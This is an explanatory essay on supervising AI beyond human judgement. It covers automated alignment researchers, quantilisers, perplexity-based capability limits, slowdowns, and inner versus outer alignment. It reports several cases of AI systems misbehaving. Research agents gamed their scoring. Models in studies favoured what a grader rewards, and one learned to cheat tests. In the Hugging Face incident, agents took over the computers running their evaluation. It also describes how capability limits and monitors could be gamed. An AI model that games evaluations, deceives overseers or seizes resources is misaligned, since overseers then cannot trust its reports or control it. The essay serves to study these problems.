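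OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 after both leaders left, and Leike joined Anthropic. He still held to the plan in *Alignment is not solved*, which says that "our job is not to align superintelligence directly". In his view, people only need to build a model that matches them at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. He expects that they can check its work, because alignment research is their own field. If people can solve the whole problem, an AI of equal ability should be able to as well, and it can work faster and in many copies.

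In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith adds that building such a researcher is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. It may be possible even when building the superintelligence directly is not.

By January 2026, according to Leike, Claude was writing almost all of the research code and doing most of the transcript reading. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25 per cent of their staff to keep their AI tools.

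Pachocki put a similar plan first among OpenAI's priorities in September 2026: build an automated AI researcher, work with it on alignment, and find ways to keep people involved. But the automated researcher would also make AI more capable, and Pachocki warns that progress in alignment may not sufficiently outpace progress in general intelligence.

### Nine agents and a measurable problem

In April 2026 Anthropic published a test of the idea, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model with a weak supervisor. The supervisor was a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the student was a 4-billion-parameter one. The Qwen models had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, the kind of task on which Burns and colleagues had their weakest results. Each method's score was its performance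 gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between the supervisor and a fully supervised student that the method closed.

Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 of computing and model use.

Each agent ran its own experiments, shared findings and code with the others, and sent predictions to a separate server that returned a PGR. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or changing the weight given to different examples. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, though they still scored almost three times as high as the people. The agents did worse with a fixed workflow because it had them run full experiments before testing an idea on a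 small scale.

The agents' real advantage is smaller than the gap between 0.97 and 0.23. They could submit as many predictions as they liked, and the best of many scores on one test is partly due to luck. The agents also gamed the scoring in ways that none of the researchers had predicted, although Anthropic disqualified the gamed entries it detected.

New tasks are a better test of these methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The code score was still twice the human result. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the guesses the student made before training, which were much less accurate on code.

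### How one of the methods works

One of the agents' methods, which had a PGR of 0.78, estimates how far to trust each of the supervisor's labels.

1. The program asks the untrained student which of two answers, *A* or *B*, is better. It tries several wordings and both orders, and records how strongly the student leans each way.
2. For each pair, it notes the supervisor's confidence, the strength and consistency of the student's leaning, and whether the two agree.
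3. It uses these features to estimate how often the supervisor would choose *A* if *A* were better, and how often if *B* were better.
4. It combines the student's leaning with the supervisor's choice to get a new label.
5. It trains the student on the new labels, uses the improved student to estimate the supervisor's errors again, and revises the labels. It does this twice.

The fourth step uses Bayes' rule. If the student gives *A* a probability *p* of being better, and the supervisor chooses *A* with probability *t* when *A* is better and *f* when it is not, then

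$$P(A\text{ is better}\mid\text{supervisor chose }A)=\frac{p\,t}{p\,t+(1-p)\,f}$$

Suppose the student gives *A* a 30 per cent chance of being better, and on pairs like this one the supervisor chooses *A* 80 per cent of the time when it is better (*t*) and 40 per cent of the time when it is worse (*f*). If the supervisor chooses *A*, the new label gives *A* a probability of 46 per cent, so the program still slightly favours *B*. With a more reliable supervisor, for which *t* is 90 per cent and *f* is 10 per cent, the label would be 79 per cent and the program would favour *A*.

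The program has no access to true answers, so it picks the error rates that best explain the supervisor's labels, given the student's leanings. It can therefore correct only the supervisor's mistakes that the student doesn't share. If the grid company's engineers and its AI both favoured reassuring reports, the program would treat their agreement as evidence that the engineers were reliable.

When Wen and colleagues tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was 0.5 points, within the noise. Sonnet's leanings on the production data were too weak to correct many labels. For instance, when *p* is 50 per cent, the formula gives *A* a probability of 67 per cent with the first supervisor above, so the supervisor's choice stands. The researchers asked the model for only a one-word choice, and they suspect that letting it reason first would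 have produced more useful leanings.

### Fixing ten known failures

A second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), gave the agents problems closer to a safety team's daily work. It covered ten faults that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train it out of a small open model.

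The agents began with a survey of published methods. Each agent then proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Another copy of Opus 4.8 checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying the behaviour of a stronger model. The agent could then train the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor and receive a score. This went on for up to 48 hours.

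The researchers combined the results of three to five tests of the same fault into one score by multiplying them and taking a root. A method that closed 90 per cent of the gap to perfect behaviour on two tests and none of it on a third therefore scored zero, although its ordinary average would have been 60 per cent. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and hid one test of each fault from the agents.

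Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the fault. For each fault, the leading method also improved results on the hidden test, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when the agents optimised for only one test, the improvement did not carry over.

Twenty-eight human safety researchers had up to eight hours each to devise methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best score was the highest of roughly 150 attempts. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference.

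In the experiment most relevant to the plan, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to align a slightly stronger model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours and with about 2,400 examples, Sonnet closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8.

This is an impressive result, but the two models were almost equal, scoring 156 and 158 on an index of general ability. Sonnet was optimising for the automated audit that measured its success. The audit covered only the ten known faults, and nobody tested whether the improvement would survive heavy training on other tasks. A version of the study with a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), states the result more precisely.

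### Research without an answer key

In both studies, people had built a test before the agents began. The April agents could raise the PGR only because the researchers had the true labels and hid them. Anthropic says it deliberately chose a problem that was unusually easy to automate, and that most alignment problems are much less neat.

The plan eventually has to produce a way to supervise AI on work that no human understands, and there is no hidden set of labels to test it against. Suppose an AI doing alignment research gives the grid company a training method and a thousand pages of evidence that the method makes grid planners honest. Even if the method worked on every schedule and substation with a known answer, the company must still decide whether those results apply to the thirty-year redesign. Nobody can check that decision against a correct one, so the company lacks a teacher for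 the AI researcher as well as for the planner.

Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it.

| Kind of research | How people check it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | They see whether a measurement improves | Raising a PGR |
| "Normal science" | They use experiments, predictions and mathematics | Testing whether training on insecure code changes a model's other behaviour |
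| "Conceptual research" | They think and argue about it | Judging whether all the evidence together shows that a new AI is safe |

People have a good record of judging the first two kinds, but experts in conceptual fields such as philosophy and forecasting the distant future keep disagreeing. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build a human-level alignment researcher without major new conceptual work, but he assumes that aligning superintelligence will require such work.

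*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by researchers at AISI, argues that automating alignment research could fail even if the AI doing the research isn't trying to sabotage it. Training the AI on human approval would not remove the mistakes that reviewers miss, and some of these may be unlike any that people make. For instance, an AI might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Later experiments expose such errors in most sciences, but in alignment research a mistake might not become apparent until a misaligned AI is released.

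A reader of *Alignment is not solved* raised the related objection that science corrects itself because independent groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model may all make the same ones. Research also involves small judgements throughout, such as what to plot and which results look interesting, so people can't isolate and check them all. Leike replied that most of these judgements don't matter much, and that people will keep evaluating the important results for some time. Leike added that it is unclear how to get far beyond human level, but "that's for the automated researcher to figure out".

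Leike's reply works for the first AI that does alignment research, whose output people can read. The reply is weaker when applied to that AI's conclusions about a superhuman successor. People might follow every experiment and still misjudge what the experiments imply, just as the grid engineers can check every substation and still misjudge the grid as a whole.

### Using checkable research to open up the rest

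Carlsmith thinks people could use research they can check to learn how to judge research they can't. AI agents could run thousands of experiments on methods such as debate and recursive reward modelling, using questions to which somebody knows the answer. For example, developers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could reach those results with the model's help. In philosophy, the agents could plant subtle errors in arguments and measure which kinds of help let people find them.

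People can also study how the AI produces its work, for example by measuring how well training on easy problems carries over to harder ones people can still grade. The results are evidence about problems too hard to grade, unless the model behaves well only while people can check it. Carlsmith therefore puts great weight on detecting deliberate deception. A developer would also need enough time to do this before more capable systems arrived.

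Anthropic replies that solving a measurable problem could help with problems that nobody can measure. If its agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked across many fields, developers could use it to train the agents themselves on tasks that are hard to grade, such as planning a research project. Human judgements would serve as the weak labels.

The logic is sound, and it is a good reason to work on weak-to-strong training first. But the results so far don't show that such a method exists. The best one lost half its PGR on code, and the one Anthropic tried in production had no clear effect. Even a method that succeeded in every measurable field would still have to generalize to a field where nobody can calculate a PGR. We might not be able to tell from unlabelled data alone whether the method helped there, as Li and Cai's coin example showed.

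Leike suggests partial remedies for tasks that are hard to grade. Developers could train models on examples of good research judgement, let them try many ideas that an expert would reject, and have them repeat the most interesting experiments many times. Repetition guards against chance results, though it can't show whether an experiment measured the right thing. Leike also reports that Anthropic spent much of 2025 on hard-to-grade tasks without much progress.

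### Do people still understand the research?

People cannot oversee AI research that they don't read, even if they could understand it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* argues that the volume of AI output may overwhelm human oversight long before its difficulty does. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google say that AI writes at least 75 per cent of their new code. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

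The paper proposes that independent auditors choose pieces of an AI company's research and question the people responsible, much as examiners question a doctoral student. Those people may use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer the questions. At least one of them has to understand each important part of the design, the code and the research process. If they fail, the company must stop developing that work, and pause any release that depends on it, until the people questioned can show that they understand it.

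A company could audit a random sample of projects instead of all of them. If people failed to understand a quarter of the projects, 17 random audits would have a 99 per cent chance (1 − 0.75<sup>17</sup>) of finding at least one such project. If they failed to understand only 5 per cent, the company would need 90 audits for the same chance.

Such audits could stop a company from approving research that nobody has understood, which would make Leike's assumption about readable work more realistic. They would also slow research down, so companies in a race may resist them.

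However, the proposal does not expect staff to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, because nobody in the industry can yet do so reliably. A team could therefore meet the standard by explaining exactly how its AI researcher trained and tested the grid planner, without knowing whether the planner's answers about year nineteen would be truthful.

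## Could AI be kept close enough to human level to supervise?

To avoid work that nobody can judge, the grid company could ask its AI only for plans that a good human planner might have written. Its engineers can't fully judge a human planner's thirty-year plan either, but countries have run their grids on such plans for generations, and few of the plans have ended in disaster. AI companies could set a similar limit on whole models by agreeing not to build any that are too far beyond human ability.

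### Picking from the better human plans

A program that looks for the highest-scoring action will take an extreme one if it scores well. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a program told to win money on the stock market, which would have no regard for whether it caused a crash. The post announced a paper by Jessica Taylor, who proposed a milder program, the quantiliser. The grid company could use one like this:

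1. It trains a model to imitate its planners, so that the model proposes each possible plan about as often as they would.
2. It scores the proposals, for example by estimated cost.
3. It keeps the best-scoring fraction *q* of them, say the top 1 per cent.
4. It picks one of those at random.

If the planners would propose plan *a* with probability γ(*a*), the quantiliser picks it with probability at most γ(*a*)/*q*. Let *c*(*a*) be the harm that the plan would do, which is zero or more. The expected harm is then

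$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantiliser}}[c]\;\le\;\sum_a \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}\,c(a)\;=\;\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}[c]$$

With *q* = 0.01, the expected harm is at most 100 times what the planners would cause. If one in a million of their plans would black out the country, the quantiliser has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking such a plan. This bound holds even if nobody notices the flaw in those plans and they get the highest scores.

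The bound is only useful if disasters are very rare among human plans.

| Fraction kept, *q* | Most often it picks a disaster, if 1 in 1,000,000 human plans is one | The same, if 1 in 1,000 is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain imitation) | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.001% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 100% |

The last column shows the results for the panel of engineers who scored one flawed plan in 1,000 above every sound one. This is the worst case, because flawed plans make up a tenth of the top 1 per cent. Taking the best of 100 plans was about as risky, at 9.5 per cent. *explained simply quantilizers*, an introduction to the idea, says that these programs pick from many mild actions and very few extreme ones. Whether that is true depends on how the plans are scored, because extreme plans can be rare overall but common among the highest-scoring ones.

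The bound also applies only to one choice at a time. Suppose a pricing rule and a battery contract are harmless separately but cause a blackout together. If the planners would choose each independently once in 1,000 times, they would choose both once in a million times. A quantiliser that makes the two choices separately, with *q* = 0.01, could choose each once in 10 times and both once in 100 times. That is 10,000 times as often as the planners, so the company should apply the method to whole plans.

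A quantiliser is no help when the task needs something no human would do. If the planners would think of a brilliant redesign once in a billion plans, the company would have to set *q* at about two in a billion to get it half the time, and the bound would then allow 500 million times the human level of harm. If they would never think of it, no value of *q* would produce it. The company can use a quantiliser to get a very good human plan with a much tighter bound on harm, but not much more.

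### Staying near the starting model

RLHF's penalty for moving away from the starting model, which learned from people, is a looser version of the same idea. For a reward *r* and a price β, the system that does best overall gives answer *y* the probability

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. A quantiliser uses only the order of the scores, but here the size of the lead matters. Suppose the starting model gives a disastrous plan a probability of one in a million, the reward model wrongly scores it highest, and all the other plans tie. With β = 0.1, the two methods compare as follows.

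| Lead of the disastrous plan | Chance under the penalty | Chance under a quantiliser, *q* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0.015% | 0.01% |
| 1 point | 2.2% | 0.01% |
| 2 points | 99.8% | 0.01% |

Raising β makes the system more cautious, but a big enough scoring error still outweighs that caution. A fixed limit on the KL divergence would have a similar weakness, because the divergence is an average over all the answers. The quantiliser's divergence from the planners is ln 100, or about 4.6, but another system with the same divergence could pick the disastrous plan 38 per cent of the time.

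The penalty lets a system improve much further than a quantiliser would, so it is more useful and less safe. A company that wants a more capable system can lower β. Neither method stops a developer from building a system its staff can't supervise, unless the developer chooses to limit the system's capability.

### A limit for every developer

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that people may be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it is vastly beyond their understanding. The limits would rise as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. At the first limit, the main test would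 be whether people can still monitor the model.

Altman and Brockman want to set the limits using perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose a model reads "The" and gives the actual next word, "lights", a probability of 1/8. It then gives "went" 1/4 and "out" 1/2. Its perplexity on these three words is

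$$\left(\tfrac18\times\tfrac14\times\tfrac12\right)^{-1/3}=64^{1/3}=4$$

A perplexity of 4 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words. A perfect predictor would score 1. Developers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or loss, which here is ln 4, or about 1.39.

Pachocki had suggested the measure eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives figures for how well OpenAI's models predict the company's internal code. The third column converts each figure into the typical probability a model gives the right token.

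| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

Small gains in prediction have come with very large gains in ability, and it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. Under the proposal, developers would stop at an agreed score until they reached a milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to reading the model's written reasoning. Pachocki set no first limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits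 Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that the proposal doesn't settle how to measure the milestone or who would verify it.

The proposal concerns AI's ability relative to people's, but no perplexity value corresponds to human ability, which is not a single level anyway. Pachocki wrote in September that an AI can become very useful or very dangerous without matching every human skill, if it surpasses enough of them. The model at 0.76 was already beyond its teachers in parts of mathematics, where people can supervise it with a proof checker. A much weaker model could write a grid plan that no engineer can assess. Any single limit would therefore be too strict for some work and possibly too loose for the grid redesign.

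### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed OpenAI's figures and published Anthropic's own in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), but argued that using loss as a limit has serious drawbacks.

Loss measures only pretraining, so it misses what the model gains from later reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's internal version of an index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests of ability into one scale. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports these figures for OpenAI's models.

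| Model | Loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Three Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Pachocki had already conceded that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity.

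Loss is also easy to game. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer could adjust its training, at almost no cost, so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. For example, a developer might leave out some of the kind of text the test uses. Losses are hard to compare even between honest developers, because they use different data and divide text into tokens differently.

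Kaplan's other objection is the most relevant to the lack of a human teacher. Kaplan argues that developers who may not improve pretraining will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. In its automated tests, misalignment scores fell as the pretrained models got larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, though Kaplan warns that larger models may also be better at noticing that they are being tested. Still, because reward signals fail on the hardest tasks, it would be odd to address that problem with a rule that made developers rely on them more.

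Kaplan would keep loss as a measure but have developers also track what a model can do after training, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Outside auditors would work inside the companies. These changes would make the limits much harder to game, but companies would have to agree on several measures instead of one.

*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) suggests limiting the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. To discourage companies from relabelling capability work, its definition counts unclear cases as capability work. But a limit on computing power slows progress less if companies keep finding ways to do more with the same amount. A researcher at the AI testing organisation METR, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, says much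 of the recent speed-up seems to come from such gains.

### Slowing down

Pachocki wants voluntary slowdowns as well as a better measure. In September, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer", and hoped that slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. By November, the more specific concern was that AI could produce a rush of improvements in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it had just done in mathematics. OpenAI's post argues that work on alignment and monitoring is unlikely to keep up.

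Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, says building AI as fast and easily as possible would create about a 50% chance of an AI takeover. Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now, because they are not ready to stop safely later. In an interview quoted by thezvi, Christiano explained that if a company built a very powerful model and then held it back, there is a good chance that somebody would steal it or that it would leak. The company's safety staff might also fail to notice that things were going wrong.

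A slowdown would help with the lack of a teacher only if people used the time to get better at judging AI's work. If the grid company waited five years before judging the redesign, it would need to use that time to test tools for reading a model's internal activity, critics or debate on problems with known answers.

Caution also costs money. If the company rejects every plan its engineers can't follow, it may pay more for power than a rival that accepts such plans, at least until the rival has a grid failure. AI companies face the same pressure. In September OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models so that staff could work on safety and security, at what it calls "a real competitive cost". Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, says that outside testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether its Astra model was safe, and that OpenAI released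 it anyway. OpenAI has said in its safety framework since 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections.

Laws could spread the burden of slowing down across developers. On the day of OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would let the government block unsafe models and might also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Amodei said Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, but he rejected a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, wants a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

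Amodei has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. A slowdown by American companies may shrink the lead less than expected, because Chinese companies would have less to copy. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods.

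### Strong AI for defence

Pachocki considers defence against other AI the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly. Models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and there is only a short time to use the best ones to secure critical infrastructure. Pachocki expects people will later need powerful, aligned AI to stop rogue agents as they act and to invent new protections, but warns against using this need as an excuse for recklessness. BetaKit reports that Christiano also sees risks in refusing to use such systems while other people, companies and countries do.

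Boaz Barak of OpenAI hopes to keep aligned AI far enough ahead of misaligned AI to contain it. But in *Being Against Handoverism*, thezvi says that even this plan needs a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set one.

The defence argument is strongest for work that people can check. An AI could search the grid company's control software for security holes, and the engineers could confirm each hole and test the repair, though they could not prove that none were left. The company could use the AI for this without letting it redesign the grid. A limit on training would prevent both uses, because the developer could not build the model at all.

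## Is the missing teacher really the hard part?

Most of the proposals so far try to address the problem that nobody can judge the grid redesign. Some researchers think the learner is the harder problem, because it may pick up the wrong aim from even the best teaching. Two thought experiments help separate these problems. In one, the grid company has a perfect judge and an ordinary AI, and in the other it has an ideal learner and ordinary human teachers.

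### A perfect judge

If a judge scored every action in training as fully informed customers would, training would no longer reward a reassuring report over a better plan. If the judge were still available after training, the company could also use it to check each finished redesign and reject the bad ones, whatever the AI's goals were. A perfect judge would therefore solve most of the problem posed by the redesign itself.

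The remaining danger is what the AI does when the judge is absent. An AI whose goal is reliable power for customers and an AI whose goal is high scores behave identically in front of a perfect judge. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) uses the term "reward-seeking" for acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. In one example, a user asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader would reward even ones, and the model answered 4.

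To measure this tendency, they trained two copies of a model on invented articles. One copy read that graders reward a certain coding style and that OpenAI's leaders prefer the opposite. The other copy read the reverse. The researchers then compared how often each copy used the style:

$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}(\text{grader likes it, leaders don't})-\text{rate}(\text{leaders like it, grader doesn't})$$

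If the first copy uses the style 80 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. In a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training, the gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning continued. The model's preferences between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, changed much less. Late in the run, the model's belief about whether the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task also had far more effect on whether it kept a promise to a supervisor.

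These models learned from imperfect graders, so the experiment can't show how a model trained by a perfect grader would behave. Højmark and colleagues argue that such a model could still go wrong where nobody is grading.

A model can learn a bad habit from perfectly labelled data if the labels cover only results. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, prompted a model in a way that encouraged cheating on programming tests, threw out every solution that cheated, and trained the model on the rest without the prompt. The model cheated more after this training. Half of the reasoning that came with the honest solutions mentioned a test case, and 32 per cent stated an intention to pass the tests. A judge who also read the reasoning might have caught some of this.

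A perfect judge might also be too expensive to consult millions of times, as *Reward model hacking as a challenge for reward learning* points out. The developer would then train a reward model to stand in for the judge, and the AI could exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* describes when a perfect judge would be enough. Decisions are low-stakes if no small number of them matters much, so a developer can keep scoring the AI's work and retraining it before anything irreversible happens. Suppose the AI makes *T* decisions, a bad one costs at most ρ, and *k* decisions pass before each lesson takes effect. Christiano argues that the total loss, compared with an aligned AI, then grows no faster than about

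$$\rho\,k\,\sqrt{T}$$

Ignoring constants, with *k* = 10 and a million customer notices, the loss is equivalent to 10,000 of the worst possible notices, or 1 per cent of the total. With 100 million notices, the share falls to 0.1 per cent. The proof covers a simpler kind of learner than a neural network, though Christiano expects something similar to hold. A good long-run average doesn't protect against a mistake in the redesign, which is a single huge decision.

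### A perfect learner

Now suppose the AI faithfully adopts whatever people teach it and doesn't pursue high scores or hidden aims. It would write excellent notices, but its approach to the redesign would depend on what "faithfully" means.

If the AI adopts its teachers' judgements, it also adopts their errors, so it would sincerely favour the plan with the more reassuring report. If it adopts their aims instead, it would look for a sound plan even when they would choose a bad one. But it would have to infer those aims from the teachers' fallible judgements, which are consistent with many possible aims.

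An ideal learner would therefore remove the risk of hidden motives, but the problem of work that people can neither do nor judge would remain. The company's AI would mean well and still have no reliable way to learn which redesign was better.

### Hubinger's comparison

Hubinger complained in 2020 that most research on the leading proposals had focused on outer alignment at the expense of inner alignment, so his overview assessed 11 proposals on both, as well as on cost and usefulness. Five of the proposals show the pattern.

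| Proposal | Outer alignment | Inner alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate a person who consults the model | Depends on whether a huge team of people consulting each other would give good answers | An overseer has to notice deception before the model learns to hide it |
| Seek the approval of a person who consults the model | Hard to guarantee, because the model may game the approval | Rewarding approval may make deception more likely |
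| Debate | Depends on whether honesty is the winning strategy | Has to rule out deception even though one side may argue for something it doesn't believe |
| "Microscope AI": train a model only to predict, then study what it has learned | Probably fails if developers push prediction to perfection | May be safe if people can detect and stop any pursuit of goals |
| "STEM AI": train a model only on science, engineering and mathematics | Probably fails in the limit | May be safe, partly because the model never learns about people |

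Hubinger leaves open whether most of the proposals with good training signals would achieve inner alignment. But nearly all the proposals need some way to tell whether a model is deceiving its overseers, and a better training signal doesn't supply one. Microscope AI and STEM AI might each be safe in practice despite a poor training signal, but they would be less useful. A STEM AI could not help with alignment research, for example, and it could hardly plan a grid whose success depends on how households behave.

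By 2025 Hubinger was describing the two problems as more closely connected. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* lists three ways that training could produce a misaligned system, with Hubinger's rough estimates from early 2024 of the chance that each leads to catastrophe. Learning to predict text might produce such a system on its own (5 to 10 per cent, since lowered to 1 to 5). Reinforcement learning might bring out a badly behaved character that the model had learned to imitate (10 to 15 per cent). Hubinger still worried most that training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, might create an agent that seeks money and influence and hides its aims (20 to 25 per cent).

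The essay argues that developers had so far faced only the easy form of inner alignment, because people could still recognise the bad behaviour. Once people can't recognise it, they also can't tell whether a fix has worked. On this view, much of the difficulty of inner alignment comes from the missing teacher.

A reader of the essay's Alignment Forum version replied that developers could use today's fairly well-aligned models to monitor the next generation. The incidents of 2026 weaken that reply, because Anthropic says its pre-release audits did not reveal that its models had such severe problems.

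### Turner's critique

Alex Turner (2022), in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, argues that dividing alignment into outer and inner parts turns one hard problem into two extremely hard ones. Developers would have to find a training signal that no clever system can exploit (outer alignment), then make the system care about nothing else (inner alignment). Turner thinks both steps are unnecessary.

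The argument starts from what a reward does. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, after the system takes action *a* in situation *s*, the algorithm changes the network's numbers θ by

$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

The last factor is the direction that makes the action more likely, *r* is the reward and η sets the step size. The reward only scales the update, and reverses it if the reward is negative. Nothing in the formula makes the reward one of the network's goals. Turner compares the reward to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. For example, a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws, even though that isn't the behavior the trainer ultimately wants.

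Turner also points to people, who have reward circuits in their brains but don't live for the sake of activating them. A soldier who dies to protect friends is acting on values that past rewards helped form, not seeking another reward.

If Turner is right, nobody may need to score the grid redesign. The scores matter most early in training, while people can still judge the work and the AI's values are forming. Later, a superintelligent AI that wanted to keep its values could prevent further training from changing them. Unlike an AI that cared about the panel's scores, one that had come to care about customers from its work on notices and schedules would have no motive to look for plans that fool the panel.

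One reader objected that consistent mistakes in the training signal would keep shifting the AI's values as training went on. Christiano had pointed out, in comments on a draft of the essay, that a reward only has to be close enough to what people want that, in situations the AI can reach, the AI can't predict where the two differ. Turner agreed, but this is still a demanding standard for the redesign, because an AI that understands the plan better than the panel does can often predict the panel's mistakes.

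Later evidence is mixed. Turner expected AIs probably wouldn't end up mainly pursuing their reward, but the o3 results show more interest in the grader than that suggests. The experiment with perfect labels, which Turner helped run, supports the claim that training can strengthen something other than what the labels describe. According to Shapira, in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*, Turner believes technical alignment research is going better than expected.

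Turner is right that a reward need not describe the goal it produces. For the same reason, good scores don't show which goal the AI has learned. With Turner's approach, the company wouldn't have to score the redesign during training, but its engineers would still need some way to check the AI's values before they trusted its plan.

### Systems that want high scores

In 2018 Christiano was writing about tasks beyond human judgement. His Hinton Lectures of November 2026 put more emphasis on what AI systems learn to want. According to Christiano and Wiblin's introduction to the lectures, current training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Penalties for cheating sometimes teach the models to cheat more cleverly. Christiano's main example is the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents took over the computers running their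 evaluation. He thinks it closely resembled an attempted AI takeover, except that the agents did not see people as obstacles or aim for complete control.

The training signal is partly to blame. The Korea Times' *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026) quotes the agents' reasoning: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The article blames narrow measures such as task completion and recommends specialised systems with carefully chosen measures. This is an outer failure, but as with Mythos 5's attack, a missing teacher didn't cause it.

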